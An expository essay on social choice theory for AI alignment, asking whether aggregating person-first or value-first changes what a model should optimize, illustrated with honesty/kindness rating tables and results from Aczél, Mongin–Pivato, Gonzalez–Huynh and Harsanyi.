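# Does the order of combining people and values change what an AI should optimize?

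## Two ways to turn many people and many values into one target

Preference aggregation means combining several people's judgments into one judgment for the group. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, developed around elections and public policy. The same problem arises in AI because a company usually trains one assistant for a very large number of users who disagree about how it should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should act. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it based on the disagreements.

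People also care about more than one thing at a time. Someone who asks an assistant for advice may want an answer that is both honest and kind, but a given answer may do well on one and badly on the other. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI collected a crowd's rankings of responses to contested prompts, along with explicit criteria that record the values behind the rankings. A developer with this kind of data needs to combine many people and many values into one verdict on each response. The developer can combine each person's values first and then the people, or the people first and then the values. The order can reverse the verdict, though sometimes it makes no difference.

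### The judgment table

Suppose a user asks an assistant for its opinion of a business plan. The assistant can give response X, which praises the plan as brave and adds that the numbers do not yet work, or response Y, which is vague and commits to very little. Two people, Ana and Ben, rate both responses from 0 to 10 on honesty and on kindness. Ana finds X honest but cold. Ben thinks X is warm but uses flattery to hide how bad the plan is. They both find Y mediocre in honesty and kindness.

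| Response X | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 |

| Response Y | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 |

Each of these is a judgment table for one option. It has a row for each person and a column for each value, and each cell holds that person's score for the option on that value. The table is used with two kinds of weights. A value weight is how much a value counts in an overall judgment. Value weights are shared if everyone has the same ones, and personal if Ana and Ben each have their own. A person weight is how much a person counts in the group result.

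The person-first order starts with the rows. It combines Ana's scores for honesty and kindness into her overall judgment, does the same for Ben, and then combines the two judgments. The value-first order starts with the columns. It combines Ana's and Ben's honesty scores into a group score for honesty, does the same for kindness, and then combines the two group scores. Let V be the rule for combining values and P the rule for combining people, and let Ana's row contain *a* and *b* and Ben's row contain *c* and *d*. The person-first result is P(V(*a*, *b*), V(*c*, *d*)), and the value-first result is V(P(*a*, *c*), P(*b*, *d*)).

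With equal weights and plain averages, the person-first order gives Ana (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for response X and Ben (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the group result is 5. The value-first order gives honesty (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and kindness (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the group result is also 5. Response Y gets 4 either way. Both orders pick X, and their results match exactly because plain averaging makes every cell count for a quarter of the total in either order. Under a rule that depends more on the lowest score, for instance, the cells may not count equally, and the two orders can give different results.

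Economists who measure poverty have long used tables like these. *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2011) gives an example of a society with two people, each scored on health and education, where a higher score means the person is worse off. The first person scores 0.3 for health and 0.1 for education, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.5. In the paper's terms, the person-first order is a "row-first" procedure, which starts from each person's overall deprivation, and the value-first order is a "column-first" procedure, which starts from the society's deprivation in health and its deprivation in education.

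The two orders also require different data. Going along the rows requires knowing how each person scored on every attribute. Going down the columns can combine health figures from one survey with education figures from another, even if they can't be matched person by person. The United Nations' Human Poverty Index is column-first, and Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *The “Column-First” Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation*, attribute the approach's popularity in applied work to limits in the data. An AI developer who asks one panel of raters about honesty and a different panel about kindness faces the same limit. No rater has scored both values, so the developer can only use the value-first order, whatever its merits.

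### What the scores have to mean

All of this arithmetic assumes we can add Ana's 9 to Ben's 1. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) describes the three usual kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the sizes of differences also matter, but the zero point is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a real zero, so we can meaningfully call one object twice as heavy as another.

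Plain averaging makes no sense on an ordinal scale. If Ana's 9 for honesty and Ben's 9 for kindness mean only that each ranks X above Y on that value, 5s would work just as well. But with 5s, X averages (5 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3 and loses to Y's 4, so the winner changes even though nobody's opinion has.

An interval scale does not settle the matter either, because each person may have a scale of their own. Take a response Z that Ana scores 8 on both values and Ben scores 3 on both. Compared with Y, it gains 4 points per value with Ana and loses 1 with Ben, so it wins on the plain average by 5.5 to 4. But if Ben marks so sparingly that one of Ben's points stands for as much as five of Ana's, then Ben's loss is bigger than Ana's gain, and Y should win. Choosing between Y and Z therefore requires a way to compare Ana's points with Ben's, which the table does not provide.

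If the table is transposed, Ana and Ben both give 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness. They agree completely, but it is still unclear whether a point of kindness is worth as much as a point of honesty. Weighting the values does not settle this, because doubling the weight on kindness and halving every kindness score cancel each other out. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the units.

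Christian List's *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004) examines how much depends on these comparisons. List starts from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required a rule to accept any rankings people might have, follow them when they are unanimous, and rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group always follows one fixed person's strict preferences, meets all these conditions.

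List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* gives each person several rankings, one for each value. If these rankings are the only information available, the paper explains, Arrow's theorem still applies, because each person's ranking on each value can be treated as a separate voter. Ana on honesty, Ana on kindness, Ben on honesty and Ben on kindness then count as four voters, and by Arrow's theorem one of them has all the power.

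Richer scores help only if they are comparable in the right directions. List's 2004 results separate two failures:

- Without enough comparability across people, one person becomes a dictator. If that person is Ana, then whenever Ana prefers X to Y on both honesty and kindness, so does the group, whatever Ben thinks.
- Without enough comparability across values, one value becomes dominant. If that value is honesty, then whenever Ana and Ben both find X more honest than Y, the group prefers X, however unkind it is.

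Given enough comparability of both kinds, a range of rules becomes possible, plain averaging among them. Having just one kind is not enough.

List accepts that letting one value dominate is defensible where people agree on a strict order of priority, for example that honesty comes first and kindness only breaks ties. But List also points out that people often disagree about which issue matters most at least as much as they disagree about the options on any one issue. Suppose that, on honesty alone, everybody can arrange the options along the same line and ranks them by distance from a favourite point, and that the same holds for kindness. This is enough to avoid a dictator, but List proves that Arrow's other conditions still make one of the values dominant.

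Different values may also allow different kinds of scale, which makes them harder to combine. In Hedden and Nebel's example of a person's welfare, pleasure might have a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one. One could combine them by discarding information from the richer scales or inventing it for the poorer ones, but neither option is attractive. A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to rule out any acceptable way of combining such scales. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation, and that overall comparisons are still possible, though they do not recommend a particular method for making them.

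To set these worries aside, the examples with Ana and Ben assume that a point is worth the same no matter who gives it or which value it is for. This assumption is strong, and real user feedback seldom supports it.

### Why a target is a ranking

Developers of language models usually start from comparisons rather than scores. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The probability that a person picks X over Y is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))), where *r* is the reward, so a response whose reward is 1 point higher should be picked about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the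 assistant to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, this multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where β sets how strongly training favors high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 1 and rewards of 5 for X and 4 for Y, training multiplies the odds of X against Y by about 2.7, or divides them by the same factor if the two rewards are swapped.

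So the direction of the training depends on which response has the higher reward, and adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove the stronger result that training on any reward that puts the responses in the true order will improve on the original model, even if the numbers are wrong. The proof assumes that a true reward exists, that not all responses are equally good, and that the original model gives every response a nonzero probability. According to *GOPO* (2026), a paper on training from ranked rewards, reward models can tell which of two responses is better far more reliably than they can judge how good one response is.

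In deciding what an AI should optimize, the ranking of X and Y matters more than the size of the gap between their scores. If the person-first order gave them 5 and 4 and the value-first order gave them 50 and 40, both would still push the assistant toward X. The conflict is serious when one order puts X on top and the other puts Y on top. The size of the gap still matters because it determines how far the assistant moves, and Halpern and colleagues warn that under strong training even a small gap can shift a lot of probability.

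### The same table with uncertain outcomes

Much of the theory about the order of combination comes from a related problem, in which the columns stand for possible outcomes instead of values. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana 9 and Ben 1 on heads, and Ana 1 and Ben 9 on tails. The table is the same as for response X, except that each column has a probability of one half instead of a value weight.

Here too one can start with either the rows or the columns. In what economists call the ex ante approach, one first works out each person's prospects before the toss, which are 5 for Ana and 5 for Ben, and then combines the people. In the ex post approach, one first combines Ana and Ben within heads and within tails, and then weighs the two outcomes by their probabilities. Bosmans (2020), in *Commentary on “From unidimensional to multidimensional inequality”*, also links these approaches to the two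 ways of working through a table.

| | People and values | People and uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Values | Possible outcomes |
| Weights on the columns | Value weights | Probabilities |
| Rows first | Person-first | Ex ante |
| Columns first | Value-first | Ex post |

Mongin and Pivato, in *Ranking Multidimensional Alternatives and Uncertain Prospects*, put both problems into a single mathematical framework of rows and columns, with uncertain prospects as a special case. The two problems are therefore formally alike, which lets researchers draw on a large body of earlier work.

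That work is about people who face uncertain outcomes. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the debate back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum ignores whether each person gets a fair chance. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's approach breaks down when people differ in both their utilities and the probabilities they assign. Applying these results to Ana and Ben, who care about honesty and kindness, takes an argument, because a coin toss produces only one of its possible outcomes, whereas a response is honest to some degree and kind to some degree at once. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, so anyone who wants to use his theorem for values has to explain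 why a person's scores on different values should combine in the way that payoffs from a gamble do.

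## When the two orders must agree

With plain averages, both orders gave response X a 5 and response Y a 4. The result changes if the developer still averages across values but combines people by taking the minimum, which is the lowest score anyone gives. A developer might use this rule to protect whoever likes a response least.

In the person-first order, Ana's and Ben's overall judgments of X are both 5, so the lower of the two is 5. In the value-first order, the group's honesty score for X is 1, the lower of 9 and 1, and its kindness score is also 1, the lower of 1 and 9, so the average is 1. Response Y still gets 4 in both orders. The person-first order therefore picks X and the value-first order picks Y, even though both use the same scores and the same two rules.

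This happens because the low scores come from different people. Ben gives X a 1 for honesty, and Ana gives it a 1 for kindness. In the person-first order, each person's 9 offsets their 1 before the minimum is taken. The value-first order takes the minimum first, which discards both 9s. Another response, W, gets a 9 from Ana on both values and a 1 from Ben on both. The value-first order gives both W and X a 1, while the person-first order gives W a 1 and X a 5. The two orders agree when one person gives the lowest score on every value, as Ben does with W.

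Ana and Ben each prefer X to Y overall, by 5 to 4, so choosing Y violates the Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone does. But choosing X means choosing the response that the group rates lower on both values, since Y beats X by 4 to 1 on honesty and on kindness.

The minimum depends only on the lowest score, but less extreme rules can also change the choice. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, and it is lower than the plain average whenever the scores differ. If the developer uses it to combine people, the person-first order gives X √(5 × 5) = 5. The value-first order gives √(9 × 1) = 3 for honesty and √(1 × 9) = 3 for kindness, so X gets 3 and loses to Y.

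Both rules give a response a lower score when people's scores are far apart, and the scores within a column of X are further apart than Ana's and Ben's overall judgments. With plain averaging across values, any such rule (mathematically, any concave rule) gives a value-first result that is no higher than the person-first result. If the developer instead averages across people and takes the minimum across values, the value-first result is no lower than the person-first result.

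| Across values | Across people | X, person-first | X, value-first | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | Minimum | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | Geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum | Average | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum | Minimum | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In this table, the orders agree exactly when the two rules are the same. This is nearly true in general for a large class of rules.

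### The bisymmetry equation

Suppose first that a single rule M combines both values and people. The two orders agree on every table if

M(M(*a*, *b*), M(*c*, *d*)) = M(M(*a*, *c*), M(*b*, *d*))

for all scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Mathematicians call this the bisymmetry equation. János Aczél solved it in 1948 for rules that meet four conditions. The rule is continuous, so a tiny change in a score never makes the result jump. It is strictly increasing, so raising any score raises the result. It is reflexive, which means that it returns *x* when every input is *x*. And it is symmetric, so swapping the inputs makes no difference. As Kiss (2026), in *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations*, restates the theorem, the only solutions have the form

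M(*x*, *y*) = *g*⁻¹((*g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*))/2),

where *g* is continuous and strictly monotone. A rule like this is a quasi-arithmetic mean. It transforms each score with *g*, averages the results, and transforms back. If *g*(*x*) = *x*, this is the plain average, and if *g* is the logarithm, it is the geometric mean. Without symmetry, the solutions are the same except that the two inputs can have different weights.

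Combining values and combining people are different tasks, so a developer may want V and P to be different rules. When both rules are continuous, strictly increasing and reflexive, the two orders agree on every table only if both are quasi-arithmetic means with the same *g*. Each rule can still have its own weights, so honesty can count for more than kindness, and Ana for more than Ben.

It is easy to check that a shared *g* is enough. Let honesty have weight *v* and Ana have weight *p*. In the person-first order, Ana's overall judgment is *g*⁻¹(*v* *g*(*a*) + (1 − *v*) *g*(*b*)). Combining it with Ben's begins by applying *g*, which cancels the *g*⁻¹. The group result is therefore *g*⁻¹ of the sum

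*pv* *g*(*a*) + *p*(1 − *v*) *g*(*b*) + (1 − *p*)*v* *g*(*c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*) *g*(*d*).

The value-first order adds the same four terms, but starts with the two for honesty. If the two steps use different transformations, the cancellation fails.

The argument that a shared *g* is also necessary starts with the case where V is the plain average. Each column of X can be treated as a point, (9, 1) for honesty and (1, 9) for kindness. The person-first order applies P to the point halfway between them, (5, 5). The value-first order applies P to each point and then averages the two results. The orders agree on every table only if these two calculations always give the same number. The geometric mean fails this test because it gives 5 at (5, 5) but 3 at both (9, 1) and (1, 9). If P is continuous and passes, it must have the form P(*x*, *y*) = A*x* + B*y* + C. Since P(*x*, *x*) must equal *x*,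 C is 0 and A + B is 1, so P is a weighted average too.

If V uses some other *g*, the developer can rewrite every score *x* as *g*(*x*). In these new units V is an average, so by the same argument P must be too. Leonetti, Matkowski and Tringali (2015) give a full proof for any two quasi-arithmetic means and any weights strictly between 0 and 1 in *On the commutation of generalized means on probability spaces*. The two transformations can differ by a change of units, such as doubling *g* and adding 3, but this doesn't change the mean.

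Even when the two orders agree, which response should win depends on *g*. With equal weights, both orders give these results for X and Y.

| *g*(*x*) | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 6.4 | 4 | X |
| *x* | 5 | 4 | X |
| √*x* | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| log *x* | 3 | 4 | Y |
| 1/*x* | 1.8 | 4 | Y |

Low scores count more further down the table. A developer can protect low scorers without making the order matter, but only by giving low scores on a value the same extra weight as low scores from a person.

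Some choices of *g* also require a particular kind of score. If everyone adds 10 points to every score, X's plain average is still one point higher than Y's. But X's geometric mean becomes √(19 × 11), or about 14.5, and Y's becomes 14, so X wins where it used to lose. The geometric mean therefore needs positive scores on a scale with a real zero, which ratings from 0 to 10 may not provide.

Aczél assumed continuity, but Kiss and Okamura (2026), in *On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means*, prove that it follows from the other conditions, even without symmetry. Their result covers a single rule with any number of inputs, applied to a square table. Real tables are seldom square, since an assistant may have millions of users while its developer tracks only a few values. For tables that aren't square, Kiss and Okamura consider a family of rules, one for each number of inputs.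 If the row and column results match for tables of every shape, all the rules in the family must share a single *g*. Reflexivity is essential to their result. Kiss constructs strictly increasing bisymmetric rules that are not continuous, using weights that don't add up to 1.

### Rules that ignore some changes

These theorems do not cover the minimum because it is not strictly increasing. If Ben gives a 1, raising Ana's 9 to 10 does not change the minimum. Using the minimum for both steps still gives the same result in either order, because the lowest of the row minimums and the lowest of the column minimums are both the lowest number in the whole table. The same is true of the maximum, with highest in place of lowest.

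The two orders can disagree when a rule takes the minimum across criteria and the maximum across outcomes. *Solving Multi-criteria Decision Problems under Possibilistic Uncertainty Using Optimistic and Pessimistic Utilities* (Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier, 2014) shows this with two criteria and two equally possible outcomes. One option scores 1 and 0 on the criteria in the first outcome, and 0 and 1 in the second. Its overall score is 0 if the criteria are combined first and 1 if the outcomes are combined first. It therefore loses to a sure 0.5 on both criteria in the first case and beats it in the second.

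If a rule may ignore some changes in the scores, there are more options than the minimum and maximum. Kiss and Okamura give an example on a scale from −1 to 1. Their rule takes the plain average if both scores are negative or neither is. If exactly one is negative, the rule ignores the other score and returns half of the negative one. A developer could use such a rule if negative scores stood for harm and no benefit could make up for a harm. Suppose Ana gives a response 0.8 for honesty and −0.4 for kindness, and Ben gives it 0.6 and 0.2. Combining each person's scores first gives −0.2 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, so the group result is −0.1. Combining the scores for each value first gives 0.7 for honesty and −0.2 for kindness, so the group result is again −0.1. This rule is bisymmetric, but it is not a quasi-arithmetic mean.

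### When people weigh the values differently

So far Ana and Ben have combined their scores with the same V. Suppose instead that Ana puts 80 percent of the weight on honesty and Ben puts 80 percent on kindness. Each of them now has a personal rule, V_A or V_B, and the group may also need one rule for combining people on honesty, P_H, and another for kindness, P_K. The orders agree if

P(V_A(*a*, *b*), V_B(*c*, *d*)) = V(P_H(*a*, *c*), P_K(*b*, *d*)).

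This is the generalized bisymmetry equation. Its rectangular version allows any number of people and values.

Economists came to the same equation from a different problem. They can calculate each firm's output from its labor and capital and then combine the outputs, or they can total labor and capital separately across firms and calculate national output from those totals. The question of when the two results match is known as consistent aggregation, and *Solution of the rectangular m × n generalized bisymmetry equation* (Aczél and Maksa, 1996) treats it as equivalent to this equation. Aczél and Maksa found that a Cobb–Douglas production function, which multiplies powers of labor and capital, is incompatible with even one aggregation step that simply adds. For much the same reason, using a geometric mean for one step and a plain average for the other can give different results depending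 on which comes first.

Maksa (1999), in *Solution of generalized bisymmetry type equations without surjectivity assumptions*, solved the equation for continuous, strictly monotone rules whose inputs range over intervals. Kocsis (2009), in *Solution of a bisymmetry equation on a restricted domain*, writes out the solution for a table with two rows and two columns. In the notation used here, the group result must have the form

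φ⁻¹(*h*₁(*a*) + *h*₂(*b*) + *h*₃(*c*) + *h*₄(*d*)).

Each of the four cells has its own function, and φ⁻¹ transforms the sum of the results. If everyone shares a reflexive V and the group uses one reflexive P throughout, the four functions must be multiples of a single *g*, apart from constants. This completes the earlier argument, which assumed that V was a quasi-arithmetic mean.

With the 80–20 weights, plain averaging and equal person weights, the sum is 0.4*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.1*c* + 0.4*d*, and X gets 7.4. The value-first order produces the same number only if its honesty score counts Ana four times as much as Ben. If it counts them equally on both values and then weights the values equally, X gets 5.

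### From equal scores to equal rankings

All these equations require the two orders to give the same number, but a developer mainly needs them to give the same ranking. Mongin and Pivato work with rankings from the start. They consider a ranking of whole tables and impose four conditions, which for people and values amount to the following:

- If two tables differ only in one person's row, the group ranks them by a fixed ranking of that person's rows.
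- If two tables differ only in one value's column, the group ranks them by a fixed ranking of that value's columns.
- If two tables differ only in one cell, the group prefers the one with the higher score.
- The ranking is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps.

Under the first condition, each person has an overall judgment that doesn't depend on anyone else's scores, as the person-first order requires. Under the second, each value has a group judgment that doesn't depend on the scores for other values, as the value-first order requires. Mongin and Pivato prove that a ranking can meet all four conditions only if it ranks tables by a sum of increasing functions, one for each cell. The sum has the same form as in Maksa's theorem, but they derive it from the ranking alone.

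Their proof uses the overlap between rows and columns. Ana's honesty score, for example, is in both her row and the honesty column. The group's trade-offs within either one can't depend on cells outside it. A theorem by the economist Terence Gorman extends this independence to every set of cells. A theorem by Gérard Debreu then shows that the group's trade-offs can be represented by a sum over the cells.

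The result also depends on which tables are possible. Mongin and Pivato require the set of possible tables to be open, which means that every cell can move a little in either direction. The set must also be connected, which means that one can move gradually from any possible table to any other without leaving the set. The tables that share a given score in a given cell must be connected in the same way, and so must the tables that tie with any given table. All these conditions hold if each cell can independently take any value strictly between 0 and 10. If the set is open but not suitably connected, the result guarantees the sum only within some neighborhood of each table.

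Whole-number ratings break the first requirement, so the theorem is an idealization for real feedback. A more serious limitation is that the theorem matters only where people's scores can vary independently. If Ana and Ben always agree on a response's honesty score and on its kindness score, any reflexive P returns those scores, and both orders give V(*a*, *b*) whatever V is.

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, independently reached a parallel result for uncertain outcomes without these conditions on the domain. Zuber lets the outcomes themselves be lotteries, and assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that everyone else ranks equally but that person does not. Lotteries provide the gradual changes that the proof needs. Honesty and kindness scores have no such built-in way of mixing, so Mongin and Pivato's version applies to them more directly.

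Mongin and Pivato note that their theorem can count as either a characterization or an impossibility result, depending on whether one accepts the additive form. They recall an old objection from consumer demand theory that additive utility leaves no room for complementary or substitute goods. A similar objection applies to values. Ben, who sees X's warmth as flattery, may hold that kindness should count for little in a dishonest response. But under the additive form, the rate at which the group trades Ben's kindness score against Ana's can't depend on how honest Ben finds the response. The form also has trouble accounting for people who do badly on everything. X and W both contain two 9s and two 1s, so with equal weights and a shared *g* they must tie, even though one person gives both of W's low scores.

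Mongin and Pivato's main theorem adds the condition that the group ranks columns of scores the same way for every value. Someone who thinks the trade-off between Ana's and Ben's scores should be the same for honesty as for kindness would accept this condition. Each person's cells must then all use the same function, apart from a weight for each value, and those weights must be the same for everyone. The 80–20 example fails the condition because the group trades Ana's points against Ben's at 4 to 1 on honesty and 1 to 4 on kindness. If the group must also rank rows the same way for every person, all cells use a single function *g*, with person weights and value weights. When the columns are uncertain outcomes instead of values, the result is a strengthened form of Harsanyi's theorem.

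### A weaker demand for consistency

In *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty*, Gonzalez and Huynh (2026) assume a weaker link between the two orders. Their columns are possible states of the world, which correspond to values here. Each person combines their own scores across the columns with the same rule F, and the group has a procedure for choosing options from one score per person. Their axiom, Aggregation Consistency, applies only when the group would choose the same options in every column. The group must then also choose those options after each person has combined their own row.

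Protecting the worst-off person while averaging across values breaks this axiom. Y beats X by 4 to 1 on both honesty and kindness, but X beats Y by 5 to 4 on the overall judgments. Using the geometric mean to combine people's scores also breaks it.

The axiom has a natural defense when the columns are uncertain states. Gonzalez and Huynh give the example of climate policy, where if society would choose to invest in adaptation whether warming turns out high or low, it makes little sense to reject adaptation before finding out. This defense doesn't apply to values, because there is never a moment when only honesty counts. One can still say that a group shouldn't reject the response it considers better on every value. But in the example with the minimum, the group considers Y more honest only because of Ben's score and kinder only because of Ana's, and neither of them prefers Y overall. Someone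 who gives priority to people's overall judgments can reasonably reject the axiom for values.

Gonzalez and Huynh's first theorem assumes that the group always chooses something, treats people alike, follows unanimous preferences, and doesn't change its choices abruptly. It also assumes that F, the rule each person uses to combine values, is symmetric and rises when all its inputs rise. If the two orders must also agree, the group must use F to combine people too, choosing the option with the highest value of F across people.

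The main step of the proof uses a table like X's. The first column contains Ana's and Ben's overall judgments of each option, and the second swaps their judgments. The group treats people alike, so it makes the same choice in both columns. By the axiom, it must make that choice again after Ana and Ben each combine their own row with F. For an option with judgments of 9 and 1, Ana's row gives F(9, 1) and Ben's gives F(1, 9), which are equal because F is symmetric. Ana and Ben therefore agree about every option, so the group must choose the one with the highest F. It made the same choice in the first column, so it was already maximizing F there. A continuity argument handles ties.

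Gonzalez and Huynh state the theorem as an equivalence, but their proof only shows that, under these assumptions, using the same rule twice is necessary for the two orders to agree. It is not sufficient. Let F be halfway between the average and the minimum, for both values and people. Suppose Ana rates a response 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and Ben rates it 1 and 3. Combining people first gives the response a group score of 3 on each value, so on both values it beats a response that Ana and Ben each rate 2.5 for honesty and kindness. Combining values first gives 4.5 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben, which combine to a group score of 2.25, so the response loses.

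Their second theorem drops symmetry and requires F to be reflexive, strictly increasing and bisymmetric. By Aczél's theorem, F is then a quasi-arithmetic mean, such as the plain average, and the group must combine people with the same *g*. Values can have unequal weights, but people count equally because the group treats them alike. A third theorem replaces these conditions on F with others, chiefly that the result stays the same when the inputs are grouped differently or when some neutral score is included among them. F must then be the minimum or the maximum, and the group must use the same one for people as for values.

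Much of the second theorem depends on bisymmetry, which Gonzalez and Huynh assume rather than derive from Aggregation Consistency. The other strong assumption is that F is the same for everybody. Ana puts 80 percent of the weight on honesty and Ben puts 80 percent on kindness, so they have different rules. The group therefore has no single F to copy, and neither theorem applies to them.

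## Harsanyi's theorem when each person has several values

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem allows people to judge options by different rules, so it can cover Ana and Ben with their 80–20 weights. The theorem starts from each person's overall preferences and shows how a group must combine them, which is the second step of the person-first order. Applying it to the judgment table requires further assumptions about how each person reaches an overall judgment.

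### The premises

The theorem concerns lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. An AI assistant produces lotteries whenever it generates its responses partly at random. If it gives response X 70 percent of the time and response Y otherwise, its users face a 70–30 lottery between X and Y. Harsanyi assumed the following:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
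- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, and so does the group.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries.

The axioms require a person to rank all lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps. They also include independence, the most disputed axiom. If Ana prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z, because the two tosses differ only in whether one side of the coin gives X or Y. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function. This function gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability.

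Ana and Ben can easily agree on how often the assistant gives response X, but they may disagree about how likely the business plan is to fail. The theorem does not cover such disagreements.

The Pareto principle comes in several strengths. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's 1955 paper used an indifference version and suggested a strong version in a footnote. The indifference version requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is. The strong version also requires the group to prefer one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference.

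From these premises it follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant:

*U* = *L*₁*u*₁ + *L*₂*u*₂ + … + *L*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *L*ᵢ is that person's weight. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) note that the indifference version guarantees only that such weights exist, so they could be zero or negative. With the strong version, one can always choose positive weights. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) keeps the weaker version so that a group can override a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent.

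### Why the group has to add

Suppose a developer sets the group's utility to the lower of Ana's and Ben's. Response W gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, W′ gives Ana 1 and Ben 9, and Y gives each of them 4. The group's utility is then 1 for W, 1 for W′ and 4 for Y. A coin toss between W and W′ has an expected group utility of 1, so the group prefers Y. But Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 5 from the toss, so they both prefer it to Y. The group's preference therefore violates the Pareto principle.

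The developer could instead judge the toss by the lower of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, which is 5. The toss then beats Y, as Ana and Ben want. But the group prefers Y to both W and W′, so preferring a coin toss between W and W′ to Y breaks the independence axiom. The minimum can satisfy the Pareto principle for lotteries or the expected utility axioms, but not both.

The general proof uses the same conflict. Each lottery gives Ana one expected utility and Ben another. If two lotteries give the same pair of expected utilities, Ana and Ben are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair. A mixture of two lotteries gives the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. Ana's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by *q* and 1 − *q*,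 and the same is true for Ben and for the group. So whenever the pair moves along a straight line, the group's utility must change at a constant rate.

The minimum and the geometric mean fail this test because they curve or bend. Only a weighted sum plus a constant passes it, a fact that Mongin (1994) relies on in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. The argument resembles the one about averaging the two columns of a table, but it doesn't need to assume continuity separately, because a lottery can have any probability between 0 and 1.

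Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, calls Mongin and Pivato's work on rows and columns perhaps the strongest form of Harsanyi's theorem currently available.

### Averaging people's value weights

To bring in values, suppose that Ana and Ben agree on how honest and how kind each response is, and disagree only on how much honesty and kindness matter. Let *v*ₖ be a response's score on value *k*, and let *w*ᵢₖ be the weight that person *i* gives to that value. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the scores, the group's utility is

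Σᵢ *L*ᵢ (Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *v*ₖ) = Σₖ (Σᵢ *L*ᵢ *w*ᵢₖ) *v*ₖ.

The left side is the person-first order. The right side multiplies each score by a single group weight, Σᵢ *L*ᵢ *w*ᵢₖ, as the value-first order would. If the person weights add up to 1, the group's weight for honesty is an average of the weights people give it. The group doesn't need to debate separately how much honesty matters, because the personal value weights and the person weights already determine this.

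In this example, Ana and Ben both accept the scores of two new responses to the business plan, one blunt and one gentle. Ana and Ben have equal person weights in the table.

| Response | Honesty | Kindness | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Gentle | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

The average of 80 and 20 percent is 50 percent, so the group weights honesty and kindness equally. The value-first order then gives (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 for the blunt response and (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 for the gentle one, which matches the last column. If Ana's person weight is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.25, the group's weight for honesty rises to 0.65. The blunt response then scores higher in both orders, 6.25 to 5.75.

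This agreement depends on each person adding up scores. Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to add people's utilities, but it doesn't require Ana to add honesty and kindness. One could apply the theorem a second time, to Ana alone, treating honesty and kindness as the people. Pitis explicitly allows the combined preferences to be one individual's competing interests. Applying the theorem this way would require Ana to be indifferent between any two lotteries that are equally good for honesty and equally good for kindness.

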